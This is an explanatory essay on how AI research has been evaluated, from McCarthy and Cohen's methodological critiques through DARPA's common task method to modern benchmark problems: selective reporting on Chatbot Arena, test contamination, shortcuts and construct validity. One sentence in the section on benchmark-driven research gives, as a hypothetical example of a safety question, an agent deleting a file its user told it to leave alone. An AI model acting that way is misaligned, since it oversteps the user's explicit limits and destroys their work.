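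The Turing test, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which, needed a similar fix. McCarthy accepted it as sufficient evidence of human-level AI only if the machine could pass when questioned by someone advised by a person who knew how the program worked. Without that advice, the questioner is like someone watching a stage magician, sure there is a trick but unable to find it. An adviser who had read ELIZA's script would suggest typing "I am the square root of two", since the program might well ask how long the questioner had been the square root of two. Reading finished conversations and guessing which one involved a machine was a still weaker test, because the reader can't ask anything.

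In this version of the test, examiners use knowledge of the mechanism to choose the questions, then judge the machine by its answers. Someone therefore has to understand the mechanism, which was a safe assumption in 1984, when programmers wrote nearly every AI program line by line.

### Questions for every stage of research

Paul Cohen and Adele Howe, at the University of Massachusetts, thought that researchers evaluated their work too late as well as too seldom. In 1988 they divided an AI project into five stages and listed questions for researchers to ask at each, several dozen in all.

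| Stage | Typical questions |
|---|---|
| Turn a topic into a task | Does the task still represent a larger class of tasks? How will we recognise a solution? |
| Design a method | What does the method assume? When won't it work? |
| Build a program | Have we tuned it to one example? What did we leave out? |
| Design experiments | What will we compare the program with? Are there enough different examples to support a general claim? |
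| Analyse the results | Does it work on examples we didn't use for debugging? Do we know why it works? |

Skipping an early question could ruin a later stage, as Cohen had found with a program that chose investments. The experimenters planned to compare its portfolios with an expert's, but the two rarely matched because there are many good ways to invest the same money. The experimenters had to ask an expert to grade the program's portfolios instead. This is a weaker test because experts can be generous and because their grades don't show whether the program is better than the experts.

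Cohen and Howe also described experiments that could show why a program worked. In an ablation study, the researcher removes one component and measures what changes. Many AI programs of the time failed completely when a component was removed, so the researcher might have to replace it with a deliberately crude one instead. Howe ran 125 experiments on different configurations of a program that designed mechanical parts to find out how its components affected one another. In a limitation study, the researcher feeds the program noisy or incomplete data, or cuts its computing time, until it fails.

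Some critics asked journal editors to insist on evaluation and to publish negative results, which rarely appeared. They were unsure how anyone could establish that a method was general. Running it on more problems supports that claim in the way past sunrises support the expectation that the sun will rise tomorrow. They would have preferred an explanation of why the method works, like an explanation of why the sun rises, but did not know whether AI could offer one.

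### 150 papers from one conference

Most of these criticisms rested on personal experience of the field. *A Survey of the Eighth National Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 1991) supplied some numbers, based on the 160 papers in the proceedings of that conference, AAAI-90. One person read them all, set aside ten that were hard to understand or classify, and recorded the purpose of each remaining paper and the methods used to convince readers.

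| What the paper contained | Papers out of 150 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one example | 133 | 89% |
| Some analysis | 104 | 69% |
| A description of trials beyond the examples | 63 | 42% |
| Some assessment or comparison of performance | 45 | 30% |
| Hypotheses or predictions | 25 | 17% |
| Follow-up of results, or unexpected or negative results | 24 | 16% |

Cohen called the fourth row "demonstrations", by which he meant something more systematic than showing one chosen case, such as running a program many times or comparing it with another program. Only four papers in the whole collection reported a negative result.

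These figures depend on one reader's judgement, and nobody checked whether a second reader would have classified the papers the same way. Cohen acknowledged this and published his criteria with extracts from the papers so that others could dispute them. The 17% also reflects a strict definition of a hypothesis, which excluded claims that a program would work, or would work better than a rival. It also excluded proofs of how slow an algorithm could be in the worst case, which were very common. A more lenient reader would have reported a higher figure. Differences of judgement probably cannot explain the gap between the 89% of papers with an example and the 30% with any assessment of performance.

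Cohen found two largely separate groups of researchers. One group wrote 104 papers on formal models and algorithms, usually with small artificial problems. The other wrote 37 papers on large systems built for realistic tasks. Only eight papers combined the two approaches. Of the systems papers, 43% contained any analysis, compared with 79% of the models papers, and 41% of the systems papers described nothing beyond a single example.

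### Prediction as the sign of understanding

Cohen gave several reasons why researchers learned so little from just building a working system. Nobody had claimed that the system was impossible, so building it refuted nothing. Its builders often defined the behaviour they wanted as whatever the system did. For example, "scheduling" meant whatever the part called the scheduler produced. McDermott had made the same complaint earlier. A working system also didn't show that its design was good or when it would fail.

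The point about existence was fair to most of the 1990 papers, but it isn't true of every system. Pierce had said that a general speech typewriter was impossible without a native speaker's intelligence, so building one without that intelligence would have refuted him.

Cohen wanted researchers to have a model of their system, meaning at least a rough account of how its design and surroundings cause its behaviour. The model should let them predict what would happen if they changed either one. To Cohen, understanding a system meant being able to make such predictions with some success.

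A few papers at the conference came close to McCarthy's standard. Oren Etzioni studied PRODIGY/EBL, a planning program that learned from explanations of its own problem solving. He suspected that it owed most of its success to a feature of the test problems: they contained parts that a solver could explain without recursion. When he removed this feature from a set of problems, the program did worse. He then wrote a different program that exploited the feature directly, and it did as well as the original. The first experiment suggested that the feature was necessary for the program's success, and the second suggested that exploiting it was sufficient.

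Steven Minton and colleagues started from a neural network that was surprisingly good at problems such as scheduling, where many choices have to fit together. They ran experiments to find out why, and built what they learned into a much simpler method. Start with a complete schedule that contains mistakes, pick an item that clashes with others, and move it to the slot where it clashes least. They also worked out a limit on how often this method would choose a wrong slot:

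Pr(mistake) ≤ (k − 1) · e^(−2(pc − d)²/c)

Here k is the number of slots an item could go in, c is the number of other items that constrain it, and d is the number of items in the wrong place. The right slot can clash only with misplaced items, so it has at most d clashes. A wrong slot clashes with each of the c related items with probability p, so it has pc clashes on average. The method goes wrong only if one of the k − 1 wrong slots has unusually few clashes. With k = 10, c = 50 and p = 0.5, the chance of a mistake is at most about one in a million when 5 items are misplaced. When 15 are misplaced, this upper bound rises to about 16%.

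The formula assumes that clashes are independent, which is often untrue of real schedules. It still predicts that the method should work well from a nearly correct schedule and may do poorly from a bad one. A list of successes could not have revealed this, and a user can act on it by starting with a better schedule. Minton's group later used the method to plan space shuttle payloads.

Cohen turned these examples into a method called MAD, for modelling, analysis and design. Researchers assess the environment the system will face, model how it and the design affect behaviour, build or revise the system, predict what it will do, run experiments, explain any surprises, and extend the model to other systems. No paper at the conference reported all seven steps. Cohen's own team had tried part of the method on a program that fought simulated forest fires. Their model predicted that handling problems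 in a certain order would be the most efficient, but in one of four conditions that order was very inefficient. They traced the failure to a false assumption about the program's design. Cohen argued for changing the program to fit the model, the reverse of what a physicist would do, because the model described a better design than the one they had built.

Cohen argued that the complexity of AI systems does not rule out useful predictions, because a designer seldom needs to predict everything. A rough model of one critical part, such as a bottleneck, can be enough to show which of two designs is better. This was a reasonable argument for programs whose parts people had chosen, since those people at least knew what the parts were.

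### More tests or more explanation

By 1991, DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, was introducing benchmarks into some of its programmes. Cohen thought researchers ran few experiments because they had few hypotheses to test, and that benchmarks would only give them more performance figures. He immediately admitted that this was too strong, since a common test allows fair comparisons and a bad score might prompt someone to ask what went wrong. McCarthy had similarly thought that his own news-story challenge would make a good subject for a prize, but was no substitute for scientific criteria.

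Two later researchers drew opposite lessons from Pierce. Liberman thought that comparing algorithms on fixed data, with a scoring rule chosen in advance, was a "nearly glamour- and deceit-proof" way to turn speech research into the experiments Pierce had asked for. By 2010, this method had produced many small improvements that together made speech recognition usable in many applications, without the scientific foundations that Pierce had thought must come first. Church, who had helped bring statistical methods back into the field, believed that Pierce would have been deeply troubled by the same research, because chasing scores drew people away from the scientific questions.

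Liberman has the stronger argument on engineering, because Pierce's advice would have delayed a useful technology. Church's reading of what Pierce meant by an experiment is harder to dismiss. A rising score shows that one algorithm beats another on the chosen data, and under Cohen's rule, expecting it to do so did not even count as a hypothesis.

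## How benchmarks made demonstration a standard procedure

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Like a demonstration, it shows what a system can do, but the system's builders usually don't pick the tasks, and failures lower its score.

Researchers working on handwriting recognition had a benchmark by the early 1960s. Several laboratories had published methods, but each had tested only its own method on its own samples, so nobody could tell which was best. At Bell Laboratories, Highleyman and Kamentsky asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and transferred the 1,800 characters to punch cards. They then used these characters to test other researchers' methods. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) reports that one method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, got only 19.6% of the characters right.

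Highleyman offered to mail copies to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete. Bledsoe, who had helped invent the method that did so badly, later trained it on the characters of 40 writers and tested it on those of the other ten. This is probably the first recorded split between training and test data. Researchers now routinely use such splits to check that a system can do more than repeat examples it has seen.

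### The common task method

DARPA turned this informal habit into a procedure in the mid-1980s. It wanted to fund speech recognition again, but it had to satisfy people who remembered Pierce's criticism. Charles Wayne, who started DARPA's new speech programme in 1986, had every team attempt the same task and take the same test.

The organisers define a task, such as transcribing recorded speech. They give the teams the same training recordings, with correct transcripts, and hold back other recordings for the test. The teams build their systems however they like, then run them on the withheld recordings on the test date and submit the output. A neutral referee (NIST, in DARPA's case) scores the output by a rule everyone knew in advance and ranks the systems. The teams then explain to one another how their systems work.

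Historians disagree about who deserves credit for the method. Liberman traces it to Fred Jelinek's group at IBM, which was already using it when Wayne adopted it. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, credit Allen Sears of DARPA with proposing it in 1985 and Wayne with organising the first contest in 1987.

A computer can do the scoring. For speech, it lines up the system's words with the correct transcript and counts the words that the system got wrong, left out or added. If someone says "list the ships near Oman" and the system prints "list the chips near a man", the two wrong words and one extra word make three errors in five words. The count is crude because leaving out "the" counts as much as hearing "Oman" as "Rome", though only the second mistake changes which ships should be listed.

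The score was crude, but it settled an argument about whether hand-written rules or statistical models worked better. The 1987 contest had two entrants, a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical model from BBN. Linguists had derided such models as "dumb engineering", but BBN's won narrowly. Five more teams joined the following year, and the statistical approach won easily. A panel of experts might well have preferred the rules, which drew on more linguistic theory.

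Under Wayne's procedure, the builders of the 1954 translator would have received Russian chemistry texts to practise on, and then sixty test sentences they had never seen. They could still have prepared for chemistry in general, but not for specific sentences such as "TNT is prepared out of coal". Newspapers could have printed a percentage score, and a rival team could have tried to beat it.

The demonstration still had other weaknesses. The referee looked only at outputs, so the score could not show why BBN's system won or when it would fail. The withheld recordings also stood in for the speech that people would eventually want a machine to transcribe, so Pierce's objection that accuracy could fall sharply in new conditions still applied.

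Many researchers resented the tests at first, and one compared them to being back in first grade. But the tests gave newcomers a clear problem and the data to work on it, and they gave DARPA evidence of gradual progress that it could use to defend its budget. Researchers who had objected to official tests were soon testing their own systems every hour.

### The precision of a score

The standard error of a score is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the proportion of correct answers and n is the number of items. It is 3 points for 90 right answers out of 100, and about 1.1 points for 86% on 1,000 items. The usual margin of error is twice the standard error, so the 86% score is uncertain by about 2 points either way. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many items. On MMLU, a popular test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions, an 86% score is uncertain by about 0.6 points either way.

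Suppose a second system scores 84% on the same 1,000 items. The two ranges overlap, but this doesn't settle whether the first system is better. Because both systems faced the same questions, that depends on how many items only one of them got right. If there were 60 such items and the first system got 40 of them, its 2-point lead is about 2.6 standard errors and is unlikely to be luck. If there were 200 and the first system got 110, the lead is still 2 points, but it is only about 1.4 standard errors and could easily be luck. Published tables of scores rarely contain enough detail for a reader to tell these cases apart.

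The formula accounts only for chance in which items were included in the test. It can't correct for a test that measures the wrong thing, or for a developer who tried several versions of a system and published only the best result.

### How scores displaced other measures of progress

Before 1987, AI researchers mostly judged one another's work as other scientists do, through peer review, citation and argument. Koch and Peterson call this "organic" evaluation, and contrast it with "formal" evaluation by a measure fixed in advance. They interviewed 45 people and analysed 90,000 papers to trace how the field moved from one to the other.

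In their account, organic evaluation worked badly in early AI because the leading researchers did not agree on what they were looking for. Some wanted programs that reasoned by formal logic, while others wanted programs that resembled the human mind or brain. Computers at the time were also too weak to test either idea on serious problems. DARPA, which paid for much of the work, had little basis for judging it. According to a history it commissioned, its managers judged projects partly by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.

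Benchmarks let researchers make progress without settling what intelligence was. For about two decades, researchers also used other standards. Pat Langley, the first editor of the first machine learning journal, asked for papers that evaluated methods theoretically and psychologically as well as experimentally. Authors often drew learning curves, which plot a system's accuracy against the number of training examples. A curve could show, for example, that one method reached 80% accuracy after a thousand examples while another needed ten thousand. Later authors mostly replaced these curves with tables of final accuracy.

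The balance shifted after 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won a contest on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with an error rate over 10 percentage points below its competitors'. Its design was close to one from 1989, but it was far larger and was trained on graphics chips. Researchers found they could keep raising scores by making networks and datasets bigger. Publications on neural networks rose sharply, while work on other methods stagnated. Koch and Peterson call the result a "monoculture". In a later version of the paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, they argue that benchmarks and neural networks reinforced each other. The networks excelled at accuracy, and because nobody could easily see how they worked, accuracy became harder to replace as a standard.

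Koch and Peterson also accept that AI made its most dramatic progress after this change, and largely because of it. Their counts of papers can't separate the influence of benchmarks from the simpler possibility that researchers moved to neural networks because the networks worked. The decline of things like learning curves is better evidence for their view. A method that needs less data is still valuable when it has the second-best score, but its inventor gets no credit for that in a table of final scores.

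Orr and Kang compare benchmarking to a sport. Basketball courts have standard lines, so a win in Toronto means the same as a win in New Orleans, and a standard dataset makes machine learning results comparable in the same way. Their best example is the Netflix Prize. In 2006 Netflix released 100 million film ratings from its customers and offered $1 million to anyone who could improve the accuracy of its rating predictions by 10%. It kept one set of ratings private so nobody could tailor a system to them. More than 50,000 people took part, and in 2009 a team called BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos reached the target.

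Netflix never used the winning system, which combined 104 algorithms, because its engineers decided that the extra accuracy did not justify the work of running it. The company had also begun streaming films, so it could see when people paused, rewound or stopped watching, and predicting their star ratings mattered less. Nobody cheated, and the contest measured what it promised to measure. But it gave entrants no reason to keep their systems simple, and its target stayed fixed while Netflix's business changed.

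### General ability and reliable rankings

Netflix had a specific job in mind, but some benchmarks are supposed to measure something far broader. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) criticises such benchmarks. One of ImageNet's creators described it as an attempt to map "the entire world of objects", and GLUE's creators presented their set of English-language tasks as a test of general language understanding. The paper's title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. Its rooms hold arbitrary collections, such as carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

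Their argument starts from the original purpose of the common task method. If the task is to transcribe telephone calls, someone can check whether the test recordings resemble the calls. A test of "language understanding" can't be checked this way, because understanding language is not a specific job. To choose tasks systematically, the test's designers would need a theory of what understanding consists of. In practice, Raji and colleagues say, designers assembled whatever tasks were easy to get. A high score shows that a system does well on those tasks, and any claim about understanding in general goes beyond the evidence.

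They don't deny that such benchmarks are useful, and there is good evidence that the benchmarks are. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, agrees with most complaints about benchmarks but tries to explain why they worked anyway. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked the test data away. Instead, they put it on the internet, and thousands of them competed on the same few images for years. Yet the systems that did best on ImageNet also tended to do best on other image collections. Researchers later built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web data and made it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

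The accuracy figures themselves did not carry over, even between similar datasets. Hardt concludes that the useful part of a benchmark's results is the ranking. This answers Raji and colleagues on one point, since an arbitrary set of pictures can still be a good way to choose between two designs. But it doesn't support the claim that a system with 90% accuracy on a benchmark can recognise 90% of the objects in the world.

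Hardt thinks that rankings of language models are less secure. One model may have been trained on more material like the test questions, so comparing it with another is like comparing two students when only one has studied for the exam. Hardt suggests training every model on the same relevant examples before the test. Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another difficulty. Suppose a benchmark ranks models A and B by their average place across three tasks. Adding two weaker models, C and D, can change which of A and B ranks higher.

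| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against B only | 1st | 1st | 2nd | 1.33 |
| B, against A only | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| A, with C and D | 1st | 1st | 4th | 2.00 |
| B, with C and D | 2nd | 2nd | 1st | 1.67 |
| C | 3rd | 3rd | 2nd | 2.67 |
| D | 4th | 4th | 3rd | 3.67 |

A was ahead of B and is now behind, although neither model has changed. C and D finish last overall, but both beat A on the third task. Averaging percentages instead of places would avoid this reversal, but the result would then depend on how widely scores vary on each task.

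### Choosing what to report

Builders who can't choose the test questions can still choose which benchmark results to publish, how to run the tests and which version of a model to enter. Some critics therefore think that benchmarks have only changed how builders select favorable results.

Test settings affect benchmark scores. *GardenBench* (2026) reports that outside researchers measured 65.22% for a Gemini model on MMLU, while Google had reported 71.8%. Both gave the model five worked examples before each question. The gap is more than ten times the standard error, so the cause was probably something like the prompt wording or the model version.

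The size of a reported improvement also depends on the score it is compared with. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an attempt by Chandak and colleagues to check seven papers about improving models' reasoning through further training. The papers had reported scores for the original models well below those others had published. If a model really scores 70% before the extra training but a paper reports 60%, a final score of 70% looks like a 10-point gain.

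The most detailed evidence concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can type a request, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into scores, usually on a scale where a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies tested many private versions of a model on the site and published a score only for the version they released. The study identified 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before the Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

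This is the same trick as filming sixty attempts and showing one. Even if all the versions are equally good, their scores will differ by luck, and the highest score will probably overstate how good that version is. To test this, the researchers entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four models between them. They also entered two versions of a larger model that had both looked promising in their own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

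LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* pointed out that the error ranges of the identical copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that publishes only the higher score still benefits from the noise. The standard error in that experiment was about 11 points, so the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena's own estimate, for 50 versions with 3,000 votes each, was a gain of about 11 points. This is lower partly because more votes reduce the noise.

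The operators had a stronger objection to the paper's simulation, which put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 for 20 versions in another. They noted that the gain depended on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. They also argued that helping a company find its best model is good, and that luck disappears from the score as new votes arrive. Singh and several colleagues worked for Cohere, which competes on the site. They disclosed this, and said that their inquiry began when Cohere's model seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

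Private testing may also give companies an advantage that new votes don't correct, because each test provides requests from real users. When the researchers trained a model with 70% Arena data instead of none, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result may not apply to human voters.

The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, still let developers test several private versions of a model. But Arena now marks the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until the model has received enough votes after its release, and nobody can stop a test of a public model once it has begun. This should remove most of the advantage from luck. Readers still can't see how many versions a company tried, or whether it picked the best one overall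 or the one that best suited Arena's voters.

Companies can also use different versions of a model for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes an interview in which Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the Llama 4 team had done this and that the results "were fudged a little bit". The same paper describes how OpenAI used FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, to promote its o3 model in 2024. OpenAI had paid for the test, its partnership with the test's makers was secret until the release, and only a verbal agreement prevented it from training on the problems. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on them, but readers judging the score would have wanted to know about the arrangement.

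It is less clear that companies leave out the benchmarks on which their models do badly. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks that leading developers had reported with ten that they had not. If developers were choosing flattering tests, their models should look more capable on the reported ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. A benchmark counted as reported even if only one developer had reported it once. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could have missed a small bias, though it was less likely to miss a large and general one.

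Developers have less freedom in choosing which tests to report than they seem to, because readers also expect to see the tests that rivals reported. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) collected the benchmarks from five companies' release reports and kept those that at least two had used, on the assumption that several companies had independently found them important. The choices are unlikely to be independent, because every company has read the others' reports, but this imitation makes it harder to hide a bad result.

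Developers can now choose which benchmarks to report rather than which examples to show, but this gives them less control over what the public sees. The builders of the 1954 translator could choose every sentence in their demonstration, while a company today can choose among a few dozen well-known tests, and outsiders can often run the ones it leaves out.

### What one selection rule leaves out

Rewarding high scores also affects which ideas survive. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh et al., International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) borrows the term "exaptation" from biology, where it describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later became important for another. For example, bones from the jaws of early mammals' ancestors became part of the middle ear. Ideas can also become important for a new purpose, but only if somebody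 keeps working on them in the meantime. The paper argues that benchmarks make this harder because new ideas usually score badly.

One of its examples is the long short-term memory network, a design for handling sequences such as speech. Its inventors published it in 1997, when most of the field was moving to other methods that scored better. It attracted little attention for a decade but later ran inside voice assistants. Another example is the 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The inventors did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough, but it became one of the most cited in machine learning.

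However, the conference did accept that paper, and all the other examples are also ideas that survived. Lotfi and colleagues recognise that nobody can list the ideas that disappeared. They compare the situation to conservation, where people protect species without knowing which will turn out to matter. The comparison is reasonable, but it does not show how large the loss is.

They think the loss matters more now that researchers want AI systems to be safe and understandable as well as capable. Whether a photograph contains a bird doesn't depend on the evaluator, but people have to agree on what "interpretable" means before anyone can score it. If they adopt a benchmark too early, researchers may spend years improving the wrong number. Some safety questions are as definite as the one about the bird, such as whether an agent deleted a file that its user told it to leave alone.

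Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they suggest that conferences rank papers in several ways, for instance by novelty and by performance, and accept the best from each list. Where papers are nearly equal, they would assign some places at random, because reviewers under time pressure tend to favour the paper with the better score.

### Tests built from real work

Some newer benchmarks use work that people are paid to do, which brings the test closer to what it is meant to measure. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

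A buyer can interpret these figures more easily than a multiple-choice score, because the finished project is what a client wanted. But scoring is less simple than it was in 1987, because someone has to judge whether an animation or a floor plan is as good as the professional's, and judges can disagree. The test also excludes much of what employees do, because freelance projects are work that a client can hand over with a written brief.

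METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by estimating how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds in 50% of its attempts. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

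The 27 hours is the time a person would need, and the model may finish much sooner. The model fails half the time on tasks of that length, so someone who needs nine successes in ten would have to give it shorter tasks. The tasks are largely software problems, and those behind the 27-hour figure have answers that METR can check, so the figure doesn't directly apply to work such as managing people or negotiating a contract.

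Percentage scores stop being informative once the best systems approach 100%, while a time horizon can keep growing as long as evaluators have longer tasks. At the current pace, the horizon would grow about tenfold in a year, to around 270 hours. METR would then need tasks that take a skilled person almost seven weeks of full-time work, and a way to measure how long they take.

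## Where the step from score to ability fails

A time horizon of 27 hours or a score of 90% describes results on particular tasks. People usually want to conclude something broader, for example that a model is good at programming or can reason. Psychologists faced the same problem when testing for anxiety and intelligence, which nobody can observe directly, and in the 1950s they worked out how to check such conclusions.

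### Construct validity

In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, Cronbach and Meehl (1955) used the word "construct" for an attribute that a test is meant to reflect, such as numerical ability or a tendency to be anxious. Some tests don't need a construct. For example, an employer who uses a test with wooden blocks to pick good workers can compare the scores with how well people later do the job. But anxiety has no final standard to compare scores with, because a psychiatrist's rating is also an imperfect measure of it.

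Suppose students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one.) If the tester only wants to predict sweating, that correlation is enough. If the tester claims that the test measures anxiety, a critic can reply that it measures academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat. More evidence can separate the two explanations. In Cronbach and Meehl's example, anxiety explains the results better than ambition does, because scores also correlate at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and at 0.45 with how tense the students' fraternity brothers think they are, but hardly at all with career aims.

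Cronbach and Meehl used the term "nomological network" for the system of laws that connects a construct to observable facts and to other constructs. The claim that a test measures a construct gains support when predictions from the network come true and loses support when they keep failing. Validity is therefore a matter of degree, and establishing it takes more than one study.

They also described two checks that suit AI well. The first is to see what coaching changes. A test may still be a good measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves pupils' schoolwork along with their scores, but it is a poor measure if only the scores rise. The second is to watch how people reach their answers. If most mistakes on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score doesn't show that someone is bad at mathematics.

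Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) applied this approach to machine learning in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*. They argue that a benchmark score supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that broader conclusions need more assumptions. The table applies their steps to a model that scores 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math word problems.

| Conclusion | What has to be true as well |
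|---|---|
| The model would get about 90% on new problems from the same source | The model is independent of the test problems, which are a large random sample |
| It would do about as well on other tests of school mathematics | Performance holds steady when the problems, their source or the scoring rule changes |
| It is good at school mathematics | The problems cover the subject, and the scoring reflects what counts as solving one |
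| It can reason | A sound theory explains what reasoning is and how it relates to other abilities, and the test includes the behaviour that the theory links to it |

Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that the last requirement is very hard to meet. Psychologists have worked on theories of human cognition for decades, and nobody knows how far those theories apply to language models.

Even the second step can fail. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs. The newest and most accurate models lost the least, which would be surprising if the drop came from developers tuning their designs to the old photographs over the years. The researchers attributed the drop to small differences in how they had collected the photographs.

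### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how benchmark makers deal with these problems. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, searched for those about benchmarks and language models, and used a language model to filter out unsuitable ones. Twenty-nine experts then checked the remaining 522 papers and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

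| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Scored at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Used at least some items because they were easy to get | 39.3% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

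Nearly half of the definitions were contested, including that of "harmlessness". Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5% of benchmarks. A benchmark with "reasoning" in its name can work like McDermott's wishful mnemonics, because readers may assume that a system that scores well on it is reasoning.

Building a test from whatever questions are available can distort it in ways that are easy to miss. Some benchmarks borrow questions from the AIME, an American mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a high score doesn't predict how a model will handle harder arithmetic.

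Bean and colleagues found weaknesses in nearly every paper, but this is less damning than it seems because they make eight recommendations. A paper with a 70% chance of meeting each one independently would meet all eight only about 6% of the time. Their judgements are also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The low rate of statistical testing is harder to dismiss, since a reader can easily see whether a paper reports any.

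### Test items in the training data

Developers train language models on text from the web, where many benchmarks are available with their answers. A model that has seen a question during training may be able to repeat the answer without solving the problem. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured how much exposure this takes. They trained dozens of small models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions.

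Adding a single copy of the test to the training data measurably lowered the models' loss, which is high when a model gives a low probability to the text of the correct solutions. The researchers fitted a curve to their results and estimated the lowest loss that unlimited training on clean text could reach. Almost all the models trained with one copy of the test got below that estimate.

Raising the scores took far more copies. Models trained on ten copies or fewer solved almost no problems, the same as models trained on none. Scores jumped close to the maximum at around 100 copies. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, and one copy about 0.02%.

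The gains came from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, scores fell back to almost zero. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of tokens more random, from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models, but cut those of heavily contaminated ones to as little as a fortieth of their previous level. A single unlikely token can divert a model from a solution it has memorised word for word.

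These results don't transfer directly to leading models. The largest model in the study had 344 million weights, while some current models have more than a trillion. The study found that larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but also that extra fresh text weakens the effect, and developers train larger models on far more text.

Larger models also show some evidence of contamination. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025), a critique of language-model benchmarks, cites results from SciEval, a set of science questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 65% of the physics questions that were already public, but only 26% of the newly generated ones. Contamination probably explains part of the gap, although the new questions may also have been harder.

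### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a way of getting test answers right without using the ability that the test is meant to measure. Suppose a test asks whether photographs show cows or camels, and 95% of the cows are standing on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. A classifier that detects only grass will score 95%. If every cow is instead on sand and every camel on grass, it will score zero.

Some image classifiers in the 2010s recognised cows in a meadow but missed them on a beach. Withholding the test photographs from the builders doesn't prevent this, because photographers usually find cows in fields, so the training and test photographs both tend to show them there.

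Text contains similar clues. The Winograd Schema Challenge, proposed in 2011, tested common sense by asking systems to work out what a pronoun referred to. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, the science journalist Ananya gives the example of a tree that crashes through the roof of a house in a storm. The word "it" refers to the tree if the owner has to get it removed, and to the roof if the owner has to get it repaired. A model can answer this without any knowledge of storms, because people write about repairing roofs much more often than about repairing trees.

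Yanai Elazar and colleagues tested for this shortcut in 2021 with RoBERTa, a language model that had sometimes scored over 80% on the challenge. They changed the sentences into nonsense, so that people wouldn't be expected to answer correctly. RoBERTa still got at least 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Word associations therefore explained some of its success, though the experiment doesn't show that they explained all of it.

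### Faulty scoring

A scoring program can mark correct answers wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the LM Evaluation Harness, free software that many researchers use to run benchmarks, gave MATH's own reference solutions a score of about 70%. They worked with the software's developers to fix the error, which raised the score to 100%. Some mathematics scores calculated with the software before 23 August 2025 may be wrong.

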